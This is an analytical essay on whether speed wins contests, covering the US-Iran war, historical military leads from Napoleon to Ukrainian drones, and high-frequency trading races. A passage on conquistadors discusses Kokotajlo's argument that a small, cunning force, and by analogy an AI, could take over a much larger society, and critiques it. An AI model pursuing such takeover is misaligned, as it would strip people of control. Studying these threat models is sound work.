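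Absorbing losses works if the slower side can replace what it loses or do without it. The Just Security assessment gives the example of the Allied raids on Schweinfurt in the Second World War, which badly damaged the factories that made most of Germany's ball bearings. German industry had reserves, bought bearings abroad and redesigned machines to use fewer. Iran likewise rebuilt much of its missile stock in the eight months after the war of June 2025. In the simple model, this rebuilding is a high erosion rate. The faster side may therefore do better to attack supplies. Mohan argues that missile factories and stores would have been better targets than headquarters, because a command without missiles is harmless even if it can act independently.

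Shifting a war to a slower kind of contest changes which strengths matter. Air supremacy is an enormous advantage when the contest is over who can destroy more, but Iran made the war depend on oil prices, the patience of American voters and the resolve of the Gulf states. These change over weeks or months, so a headquarters gains almost nothing by saving an hour on each decision, though a government may lose a great deal if it takes a month to persuade an ally.

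The faster side can also use this kind of pressure, as the United States did with its blockade. The blockade has probably done more than the later air strikes to get Iran to negotiate, since it is what Iran most wants lifted. That makes Iran's choice look less clever than it did in June, when Iran seemed to have found a form of pressure that its opponents could not match.

### The case that speed did its job

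Iran's losses were severe. Shuker and Milburn, who think Iran came out ahead, estimate that its missile stock fell from about 2,500 to between 1,000 and 1,200, and its working launchers from about 480 to 100. Its conventional navy practically ceased to exist and its uranium enrichment stopped. The missile figures can't all cover the same stock, because firing 2,200 of 2,500 missiles would leave only about 300. Iran may have built more during the war, or the estimate of 2,500 may have left out some shorter-range types. Even so, Iran suffered far more damage than it inflicted on American forces.

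On this view, speed achieved what it reasonably could, and the failure came from the United States changing its objectives. The official aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, navy and nuclear programme and to end its support for armed groups abroad. But the killing of Khamenei and statements by American and Israeli leaders suggested that they also hoped to bring down the regime. Later the main aim became reopening the strait, which had been open when the war began.

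Killing Khamenei on the first night made things worse for the attackers because it used up their most frightening threat before any bargaining began. It also showed the regime that it was fighting for survival, which gave it a strong reason to endure almost anything. Attackers who want concessions may do better to hold back some of their strongest threats, even if they can carry them all out on the first day.

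The closure of the strait may also have been avoidable, though the problem was not slow decision-making. Two officials familiar with the early planning said that the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait and could probably have prevented the closure by placing ships there from the start. According to the Just Security assessment, military leaders had foreseen the danger, but politicians rejected the idea.

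Those who think speed is decisive can also cite mosaic defence as evidence. Shuker and Milburn compare Iran's system to mission command, the American version of the mission orders that Boyd admired. Iran's high command was slow, but a provincial commander who already had permission to fire needed no decision from Tehran. By this argument, Iran survived because it had removed the slowest step in its decision-making.

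Much of this is right, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that speed wins wars. The United States has had at least one clear aim since April, free passage through the strait, and air supremacy has not achieved it in eight months. Shifting aims cannot explain that failure. The obstacles were shipowners' fear of a single mine, Saudi Arabia's refusal to help and the shortage of munitions, and faster targeting would have removed none of them. The point about mosaic defence is fair, but it means Iran succeeded through organisation, because it could delegate with couriers and old instructions, without buying fast software.

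### What one war can show

The United States had a large lead in decision speed, overwhelming firepower and control of the air against Iran, a country without nuclear weapons, and still did not get the outcome it wanted. This one war is enough to show that a lead in speed does not guarantee victory, even when combined with other large advantages.

We can't tell from the war how much speed helped. American forces were both faster and much stronger, so nobody can separate the two effects or know how a slower campaign would have gone. If commanders had spread the first day's 1,000 targets over a month, Iran's leaders might have escaped, its launchers might have scattered, and American forces might have lost many more aircraft. Iran also had unusual advantages. It had prepared for this war for about 20 years, and it lies beside a waterway that much of the world's oil trade depends on. A landlocked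 country with the same 31 commands would have had far less to bargain with.

The war also did not fully test whether the United States could have dominated Iran, because the United States never launched a ground invasion or used nuclear weapons. It had the physical means to do much more damage, but it had no way to get what it wanted without consequences its government was unwilling to accept. Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage does not take those consequences into account.

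The outcome may also still change. Shuker and Milburn concluded that the war had ended "on terms written in Tehran". Their article appeared on 14 July, the day the United States restored its blockade, and Iran's economy has deteriorated badly since. If the economic damage forces Iran to reopen the strait in 2027, the war will look much more like an American success, though most of the credit would belong to a blockade that took many months to work.

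## How long military leads have lasted

The war with Iran is only one case and isn't over. Older wars give a better idea of how long a military advantage lasts before rivals copy or counter it, and whether its holder can win in that time. Most of these advantages combined fast decisions with better organisation, better weapons or an opponent's mistakes.

### Napoleon and the panzers

In 1805 Napoleon marched seven corps into Germany. Each was a small army, usually of 15,000 to 30,000 men, with its own infantry, cavalry, guns and staff, and could hold off a larger enemy for about a day. Napoleon could therefore send his corps down separate roads, where they moved faster and found more food, and bring them together once one of them met the enemy. The Austrians and Prussians had no such permanent units. That October Napoleon got behind an Austrian army at Ulm and forced it to surrender before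 its Russian allies arrived, and a year later he routed the Prussian army in a single day.

The corps system gave Napoleon a clear advantage for about four years. Austria formed permanent corps in 1809 and beat him that May at Aspern-Essling, although he won at Wagram six weeks later. Russia and Prussia had also adopted corps by 1813. That summer his enemies agreed on a countermeasure, the Trachenberg Plan, which required no reform. Any army that met Napoleon himself would retreat, while the others attacked his marshals. In October the allies converged on him at Leipzig and drove him out of Germany.

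For a while, Napoleon's victories helped him win more, because he took money and soldiers from the countries he beat. But each defeat gave the loser a reason to reform its army, and his troops could not reach Britain, which kept paying for new coalitions against him.

Germany attacked France in May 1940 and defeated it in six weeks, although the French and British had more tanks, many with thicker armour. The Germans concentrated their tanks in ten panzer divisions, put radios in nearly all the tanks, and let commanders near the front exploit an opening without asking permission. The French army relied on telephone lines and detailed orders, and had sent its main mobile reserve towards the Netherlands. The panzers crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

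Boyd took Germany's 1940 campaign in France as a model, but the German generals who described it after the war had reputations to protect. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser concluded in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany had no settled plan for lightning war and that the campaign was an improvised gamble. Most German divisions still moved on foot, with horses pulling their guns. A strong French reserve behind Sedan might have stopped the panzers, so Germany won in six weeks because of French mistakes as well as its own speed.

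Similar methods took German armies deep into the Soviet Union in 1941 and 1942, but failed in July 1943 against a prepared defender. Germany attacked a bulge in the front around the city of Kursk after Hitler had waited two months for new tanks. Soviet commanders knew roughly where the attack would come, and used the delay to lay hundreds of thousands of mines, dig successive lines of defence and gather whole armies in reserve. The Germans gained about 15 kilometres in the north and 35 in the south before Hitler called off the attack, eight days after it began.

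By then the Red Army was learning to attack the same way. On 9 August 1945 it invaded Japanese-held Manchuria on three fronts. It had moved most of the force about 6,000 miles from Europe in three months, and the Japanese didn't expect an attack before the spring of 1946. The battle was over in 11 days, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. In a comment on the same website, the Japanese officer Hiro Katsura points out that Japan had already sent most of its best units in Manchuria to the Pacific. Japan announced its surrender within a week of the invasion, after two atomic bombs, so the Soviet army did not have to win a long war.

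### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Spies had shortened the gap by passing on an American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed. American intelligence analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date, which would have given the United States a lead of about eight years instead of four.

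The nuclear monopoly won the United States few visible concessions. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and a team of 39 people needed around two days to assemble one. Using them would also have meant starting a war against a recent ally with a huge army in central Europe. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked.

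The United States kept its nuclear lead over other countries much longer than over the Soviet Union. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

### Nearly thirty years of precision weapons

In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft used guided bombs to destroy targets that had once taken dozens of unguided ones. StrategyPage's *Attrition* reports that precision weapons made up 8 per cent of what US forces fired in that war, 29 per cent of NATO's fire in Kosovo in 1999, and 68 per cent in Iraq in 2003. The United States took more than a decade to make full use of its advantage, and no rival caught up in that time.

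High prices protected the lead in precision weapons. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), even the richest countries could not afford enough of these weapons for years of fighting, so they saved them for a massive first strike. Cheap drones that crash into their targets changed this, because most of their parts can be bought on the civilian market. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles, which the United States blamed on Iran, accurately hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. The attack suggests that the broad lead lasted about 28 years. Clark and colleagues now describe guided weapons as a baseline part of every armed force.

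The United States still leads in expensive weapons. Cheap drones carry too little explosive to destroy hardened targets, and no other country could have bombed Fordow as the United States did in 2025. But according to Foreign Affairs, the United States is unlikely to gain a similar lead in drones or AI.

Precision weapons helped the United States win quickly in 1991 and reach Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. Iraqi and Afghan insurgents then countered them by living among civilians and seldom gathering where aircraft could strike. The American lead in precision weapons was one of the longest in modern warfare, but it did not give the United States lasting control.

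### Weeks in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has produced much shorter leads. Daniel Patt, who works on military technology at the Hudson Institute, told Congress in March 2024 about Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. About 70 per cent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming, 6 per cent did. Patt estimated that a new weapon stays at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, according to Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2 weeks* (2024).

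Later estimates are a little longer. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, found that in the summer of 2025 both sides were developing new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The journalist David Axe, who quotes Bendett in an article for CEPA, an American think tank, gives an example. In October 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began attacking in thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. Russia's gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day in early December and fell to four by the end of the year. Heavy losses could also have slowed the Russians, who had 35,000 killed and wounded in December.

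The most recent evidence comes from the air war. In May 2026 Ukraine was shooting down about 95 per cent of Russia's propeller-driven attack drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Russia turned to faster, jet-powered drones, and that summer Ukraine stopped only 50 to 60 per cent of them. By October it was stopping 66 per cent, and in the last week of November 77.4 per cent. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) collects these figures, which come from the Ukrainian military. Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered drones that week, and 255 got through. At the summer's rates, 450 to 563 would have. The jet-powered drones had therefore lost roughly half their effect in about five months. They remained useful, though, because only 9 per cent of the slower drones were getting through.

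Some methods last longer because they are hard to counter. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable sends no radio signal, so jammers can't stop it. Ukraine began experimenting with these drones in 2022 but struggled to make many, and Russia increased production from November 2024, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). The method still works two years later, but both sides have it, so it gives neither much of a lead. Ukraine invented the method first, but Russia gained more from it at the start because it could manufacture the drones faster.

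A side could keep its lead by introducing a new method before the last one fails. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former prime minister of Ukraine who helped build one of its drone brigades, calls this a competition for time. He reports that effective units improve their drones and tactics about every six weeks. Suppose each new method works for six weeks before the enemy counters it. A side that introduces one every six weeks always has an edge, while a side that introduces one a year has an edge for six weeks a year. Yet the faster side is no further ahead after five years than after one, because each method expires. In the simple model of a growing lead, this corresponds to a very high erosion rate.

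Honcharuk's claims have become more cautious. In *Time Domain* (May 2026), he argued that a unit that updates every six weeks outperforms one that updates yearly, even with fewer people and weapons. In *Winning Time* (November 2026), he concedes that the faster unit does not cancel the slower one's firepower and that Russia "can still pay in mass". He also says that Ukraine's drone force, with about 2.5 per cent of the country's military personnel, accounts for roughly a third of Russian losses. But drone pilots can do this partly because infantry hold the line in front of them. Honcharuk also chairs a company that makes autonomous weapons, so he has an interest in the argument.

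Faster adaptation has helped Ukraine. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Michael Horowitz and two colleagues report that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 and kept gaining ground that spring, after losing ground throughout 2025. At the rate of those five days, however, Ukraine would need about eight years to retake the roughly 45,000 square miles that Russia occupies. Meduza argues that neither army can end the stalemate, because drones spot and strike any large group of vehicles or soldiers that gathers to attack.

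The war at sea is a partial exception. Ukrainian teams kept improving their explosive boats from one attack to the next, and a small force pushed the much stronger Russian fleet away from Ukraine's export routes. Kostiuk and colleagues count this as a lasting strategic gain but not control of the sea. Ukraine only had to make the water too dangerous for Russian ships, which is easier than operating its own fleet there.

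### Small forces that conquered empires

The best examples of a lead that grew are much older. Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206, and by 1279 his successors ruled from Korea to Iraq and into eastern Europe. Their horse archers moved quickly and coordinated over great distances. Farming states could not easily copy them, because Mongol boys learned to ride and shoot in childhood and each warrior needed several horses and the pasture to feed them.

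Each conquest also made the next one easier. The Mongols absorbed defeated nomads into their army and took Chinese and Persian engineers, who built the siege machines that horsemen needed against walled cities. For about 70 years, these gains outweighed the forces eroding the Mongols' lead. Their expansion slowed mainly because Genghis Khan's grandsons fought over the succession from 1260 and the empire split. Egypt's army also beat the Mongols in Palestine that year, and Mongol invasions of Vietnam and Japan failed, so even this lead fell well short of world domination.

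Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, relies on three later conquests in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor in Peru in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports that let Portugal control much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

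Kokotajlo argues that technology only partly explains these conquests. If Cortés had given his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. The conquerors also had more experience of conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with moderately better technology and cunning can sometimes take over a far larger society, so an AI might not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

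The most common objection is that disease helped the invaders win. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, and Macmillan's textbook *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much credit for the city's fall as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that it can't have reduced the Aztecs' or Incas' strength by more than about 90 per cent, which would still have left them far larger than the invaders. He at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but dropped that limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

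The 90 per cent figure is based on the assumption that a society loses strength only in proportion to its people. Under the Lanchester square law, an army that shrinks to a tenth of its size keeps only a hundredth of its strength. The law fits hand-to-hand fighting poorly, because only the front ranks can fight. But an epidemic also kills commanders, empties food stores and starts quarrels over who should rule. The Incas had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived.

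Local allies matter at least as much. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with new allies and won after a three-month siege, in which fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of warriors from peoples who hated Aztec rule. Kokotajlo reasonably counts this as evidence for the power of diplomacy, but the combined force was large, and Cortés did not create the hatred that united it.

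Afonso's success was also less complete than Kokotajlo suggests. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, so Muslim merchants could keep shipping spices by that route. And holding ports from the sea is a much smaller task than ruling India.

### Why some leads spread quickly

A rival that sees a new military method working can adopt it only if it can pay for it and reorganise around it. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) bases its theory of how military innovations spread on these two requirements, and compares innovations that differ in how much money and reorganisation they require.

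Battleships like HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, cost a great deal but changed little about how a navy worked. Germany had one in service by 1909. The new ship made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, which helped Germany catch up. Aircraft carriers are just as expensive and require a navy to learn a very difficult way of fighting. Few countries have tried to match the American carrier fleet in the 80 years since the Second World War. Most countries that worry about it have instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which reduce the fleet's value.

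By the same reasoning, a new radio frequency for a drone should spread within weeks, because it costs almost nothing and changes nobody's job. A whole system for improving drones is harder to copy. Clark and colleagues compare it to nineteenth-century railways, which every major power had but only Prussia organised for war. France watched Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and still mobilised chaotically against Prussia four years later. The comparison supports their view that an organisational lead can outlast a technical one, but not their stronger suggestion that such a lead might be "insurmountable". France copied much of the Prussian system after its defeat, and in 1914 French trains moved troops fast enough to help stop the German army outside Paris.

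Even a good organisation can lose its edge as it grows. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, badly damaged Ukrainian supply lines in 2025. Ukraine then hunted its operators, and the unit's rapid expansion probably worsened its training, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*.

Organisational capacity is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a measure of their rigidity to explain why some older ones never took up suicide bombing. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, argued that a group's size would be a better measure. If analysts can't agree on how to measure flexibility, they will struggle to predict which rival will copy an innovation next.

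The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that leads also vary because of force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. In *Military Power* (2004), he describes methods that armies worked out by 1918 to survive modern firepower. Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while others fire at the defenders to keep them from shooting back. Defenders hide, spread out in depth and hold back reserves. Biddle argues that better technology gives a large advantage against armies that neglect these methods and a much smaller one against armies that use them.

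In July 1944, for example, the British sent three armoured divisions against German positions near Caen after one of the heaviest air attacks of the war. The Germans had prepared a deep defence, and the British lost several hundred tanks to gain about seven miles. In 1991, American tanks destroyed Iraqi ones with hardly any losses. Many Iraqi crews had parked behind heaps of loose sand, which revealed their positions and did not stop shells. Biddle's argument also explains why German armour succeeded at Sedan and failed against the deep defence at Kursk.

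If Biddle is right, the slower side can end a lead without buying anything new. But his methods require junior officers to act on their own, and rulers who fear a coup may not want such officers. A lead over their armies can therefore last for decades. Drones have since made Biddle's advice harder for attackers to follow. In Ukraine, soldiers in basements and trenches can still survive, but attackers find little cover from drone cameras.

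### Ending the contest or staying ahead

| Advantage | How long it gave a clear edge | What ended it | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| German armour against France, 1940 | Six weeks | France's defeat | France, but not Britain |
| Soviet attack on Manchuria, 1945 | 11 days | Japan's surrender | Manchuria |
| Spanish conquest of Mexico | Two years | The Aztecs' defeat | About 300 years of rule |
| Mongol cavalry | About 70 years | Civil war among the heirs | Much of Asia |
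| American precision weapons | About 28 years | Cheap drones | Quick campaigns without lasting control |
| Napoleon's corps | About four years | Copying and the Trachenberg Plan | Much of Europe, for a few years |
| German armour against the Soviet Union | About two years | Deep defences and large reserves | Territory that Germany then lost |
| American nuclear monopoly | Four years | The Soviet bomb | No clear concessions |
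| A new drone method in Ukraine | Usually two weeks to three months | Countermeasures and copying | Local gains |

The first three leads lasted long enough to decide the contest, and none had to last long, because the defenders lost their main army or their capital before they could learn from their first defeats. Distance mattered a great deal. The panzers had to cover about 250 kilometres from Sedan to the Channel, but about 1,000 from the Soviet border to Moscow, and the extra distance gave the Red Army time to raise new armies. In terms of the simple model, the decisive threshold was much higher in the Soviet Union than in France.

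The Mongol lead and the American lead in precision weapons lasted because rivals could not easily copy them. Only the Mongols turned a lasting lead into an empire, because each conquest supplied soldiers and engineers for the next. American precision weapons became more common with each war, but winning in Kosovo did not make Iraq easier to govern.

### The expeditions that failed

People remember these cases largely because someone won or lost dramatically, so they are a poor guide to how often a lead becomes decisive. To address this, Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick easy targets, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the conquerors did not have a long list of failures behind their few successes. He also says that he knew of only two cases when he started, predicted a third from the same period, and then found Afonso.

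The prediction supports his argument, but there were more failures than he acknowledges. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, took more than 600 men through the American south-east from 1539 and lost about half of them without conquering anything. In Chile, the Mapuche people learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept their independence until the nineteenth century. These Spaniards had much the same weapons and experience as Cortés, but they met peoples who had no single capital to capture, and in Chile the defenders had time to adapt.

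If 50 such expeditions had set out and three had conquered empires, the success rate would be 6 per cent, but anyone who studied only those three would conclude that boldness and steel were enough. These numbers are invented, because nobody has counted the expeditions carefully enough to provide real ones.

The choice of cases also skews the durations. Many advantages fail so quickly that historians never record them, which makes the average lead look longer than it was. Others, such as the American carrier fleet, have not ended yet, and leaving them out makes the average look shorter. A fairer test would list new methods without regard to who won, then follow each until it stopped working. Horowitz comes closer than Kokotajlo because he starts from innovations instead of victories, but he studied only a handful of major ones.

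## High-frequency trading: what a pure speed race produces

A stock exchange records every order, including those that arrived too late, whereas historians mostly know about the military leads that made a difference. The effect of speed is also easier to separate from that of firepower in trading than in war. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, often react to the same public price in much the same way, and the quickest one gets the trade.

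### Latency arbitrage step by step

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose one share of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is worth $100. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to trade with anyone, offers to buy 100 shares at $99.99 and to sell 100 at $100.01. The two-cent gap between the prices is the spread. An investor who trades with the market maker pays half of it, one cent a share, for the convenience.

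Then the price of S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the same index, jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares, which trade near New York, are now worth $100.06, but the offer to sell them at $100.01 still stands. Six fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same moment.

1. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer.
2. The other five each send an order to buy at $100.01.
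3. The exchange deals with the six messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If one of the five comes first, it buys the 100 shares and gains $5 at the market maker's expense. The rest receive a message that they were too late.

This is latency arbitrage, or profiting from a price that has just gone out of date by trading on it before others can. Nobody in the example had secret information. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in only one of six jumps on average, because it has to beat all five rivals.

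### Why every firm pays for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, built a model of this contest. In a simplified version, investors arrive λ times an hour, the price jumps μ times an hour by an amount J, and investors pay half the spread, h, on each share. Competition pushes the spread to the point where

λh = μ(J − h)

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what the races are worth. If 50 investors an hour trade 100 shares each, and the price jumps by six cents ten times an hour, h comes to one cent. Investors then pay $50 an hour, and ten races at $5 each are also worth $50. The market maker collects the $50 but loses five races in six, which leaves it about $8.33. Each of the other five firms wins one race in six and also makes about $8.33, so no firm gains by switching roles.

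The equation doesn't include the number of firms or their speed. If all six firms buy lines that are twice as fast, the price still jumps six cents ten times an hour, and the races are still worth $50 an hour. But the firms end up keeping none of that money, because they go on joining the race and paying for speed until the cost equals the prize, which here happens when each spends $8.33 an hour.

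All six firms would be better off if they agreed to use slow, cheap lines and shared the same $50. But any one of them could then buy a faster line and win every race, and a firm that stops paying while the others continue will lose every race. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

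In 2010 a company called Spread Networks opened a fiber-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey that reportedly cost $300 million and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. Microwave links soon beat it, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Light needs nearly 8 milliseconds for the round trip, so the microwave links left little to gain on that route.

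Budish and colleagues measured the effect on the two products in the example, S&P 500 futures and the largest fund that tracks the index. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Yet its profitability stayed constant, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks. The median profit was about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 on a futures contract. Opportunities came more often when the market was volatile. Arbitrage between these two products was worth roughly $75 million a year.

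### Seeing the losers

Nobody could tell from one pair of products how much latency arbitrage there was overall. Ordinary market data show only changes to the order book, so they leave out the losers of a race, whose orders arrive too late to change it. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) drew on a new kind of data that includes the losers. The UK's financial regulator, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The 2.2 billion messages covered the 350 largest British stocks and included the exchange's replies to failed attempts.

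Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. That window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second).

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Random message arrivals would have produced fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The margins were so small that in about 4 per cent of races the exchange's equipment processed the messages in the wrong order, and the firm that had arrived second won. A stock's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume.

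Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for about 85 per cent of the losses. The most successful firm won 21 per cent and came second in another 18 per cent. The next won 18 per cent and lost 27 per cent. No firm came close to winning every race, because the leaders were faster than almost everyone else but not reliably faster than each other.

The money moved mostly from slower participants to faster ones. Four of the top six firms specialised in taking out-of-date offers. These four won 54 per cent of the races but had posted only 11 per cent of the offers taken in them, while participants outside the top six had posted 58 per cent.

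An average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all other trading, the races cost roughly half a basis point, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. From the British figures, Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage in shares was worth about $5 billion a year worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). This estimate extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, and it depends on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Races made up about 10 per cent of volume with a 50-microsecond window and 44 per cent with a 3-millisecond window.

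Bartlett and McCrary (2023) found far less money at stake in American trades priced from the public data feed, which ran 1,128 microseconds behind the exchanges in 2015 and 2016. Firms with faster private feeds could in principle exploit that delay, but doing so earned them only $14.4 million before costs on $3.7 trillion of trades. The two results are compatible because Bartlett and McCrary measured one narrow way of profiting from outdated prices, while Aquilina and colleagues measured any race to reach the same offer on an exchange. Households saving for retirement can ignore the cost, as Aquilina and colleagues say, but it matters to large investors.

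### Do the fastest firms stay on top?

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They estimated each firm's reaction time from how soon it placed a new trade after someone accepted one of its offers. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. The five fastest averaged more than 1,280 microseconds in 2010 but had almost caught up with the leader by 2014.

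A trading firm's revenue depended on how its speed ranked against its competitors'. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for whether a firm was among the fastest, its reaction time in microseconds explained little. The fastest firms captured more trading opportunities but did not earn more on each krona they traded. A firm near the top of the group took in about 61,000 kronor a day, almost nine times as much as the median firm.

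To test whether speed was the cause, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue grew more at the firms that moved up. This is some evidence that speed was the cause, but it comes from only seven firms.

The highest-earning firms mostly stayed on top, and the industry was no less concentrated in 2014 than in 2010, even though new firms had joined. The newcomers were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Some concentration came from mergers. Baron and colleagues checked their figures against the public accounts of five trading companies, and three of these, Getco, Knight Capital and Virtu, have since merged into one company.

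Still, no firm took over the market. In the simple model of a growing lead, speed kept adding its fixed gain, but feedback was weak. Winning a race earned a few pounds and did nothing to slow the losers, who competed again a minute later. The winner could spend its profits on a better line, but so could the other leading firms, and the exchange sold the same fast connections to anyone who paid.

Fast firms as a group displaced slow ones. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions. By the late 2000s, high-frequency firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. Investors mostly gained, since trading costs fell. People who think speed is decisive can fairly cite this case, because the human market makers did not find a countermeasure. But several rival firms had the technology, and it gave none of them control over the others.

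### Rules that cancel speed

Budish and colleagues attribute the race to exchanges processing messages one at a time, so that someone always comes first. They propose instead holding an auction every tenth of a second, which would treat all orders from that interval as simultaneous and execute trades at a single price.

A firm that can react a millisecond sooner than its rivals wins every race when trading is continuous. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, its lead matters only if the news breaks in the last millisecond before an auction, or about one time in a hundred. Otherwise, everyone has seen the news by the time the auction starts, and the market maker has cancelled its old offer. Even if it hasn't, the five firms that want shares worth $100.06 have to outbid one another, so the price rises close to $100.06 and the market maker loses almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate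 that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 per cent.

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds on purpose. IEX, which became a full American stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. In that time it updates the prices of certain orders itself, before fast firms can take advantage of them. Cboe, a larger exchange company, proposed a delay on one of its exchanges for orders that accept an offer but not for messages that cancel one. In the example above, this would give the market maker a head start over all five rivals. American regulators rejected the plan in 2020 because they thought it discriminated unfairly between traders.

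Few exchanges have adopted these ideas. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to run an auction every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. One reason, according to research cited in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), is that exchanges earn money by selling speed. Neither they nor the firms that win the race have much reason to end it.

### The flash crash

Scharre took the name "flash war" from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official inquiry, that afternoon a fund company had begun selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only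 about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

Prices stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return. Some shares traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house, later pleaded guilty to placing large sell orders in the same market that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. He also did this on the day of the crash, though researchers disagree about how much it contributed. His case shows that fast programs that react to the order book can be deceived, much as Blue was in the 2002 war game.

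Speed can also ruin the firm that has it. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $440 million without any rival attacking it. Investors had to rescue it, and Getco took it over the next year.

In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that frequent auctions would make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers who don't fear stale prices will offer to trade larger amounts. Regulators instead required automatic pauses when a single share's price moves too far. Both remedies depend on an authority that all the traders have to obey.

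### The race in 2025 and 2026

Firms still appear to be racing. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago exchange group CME, found separate trades only microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation, but the study could not confirm it because the public data leave out failed orders. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) reports that the slow US public feed that Bartlett and McCrary examined has become much faster, which narrows one gap between ordinary traders and the fastest firms.

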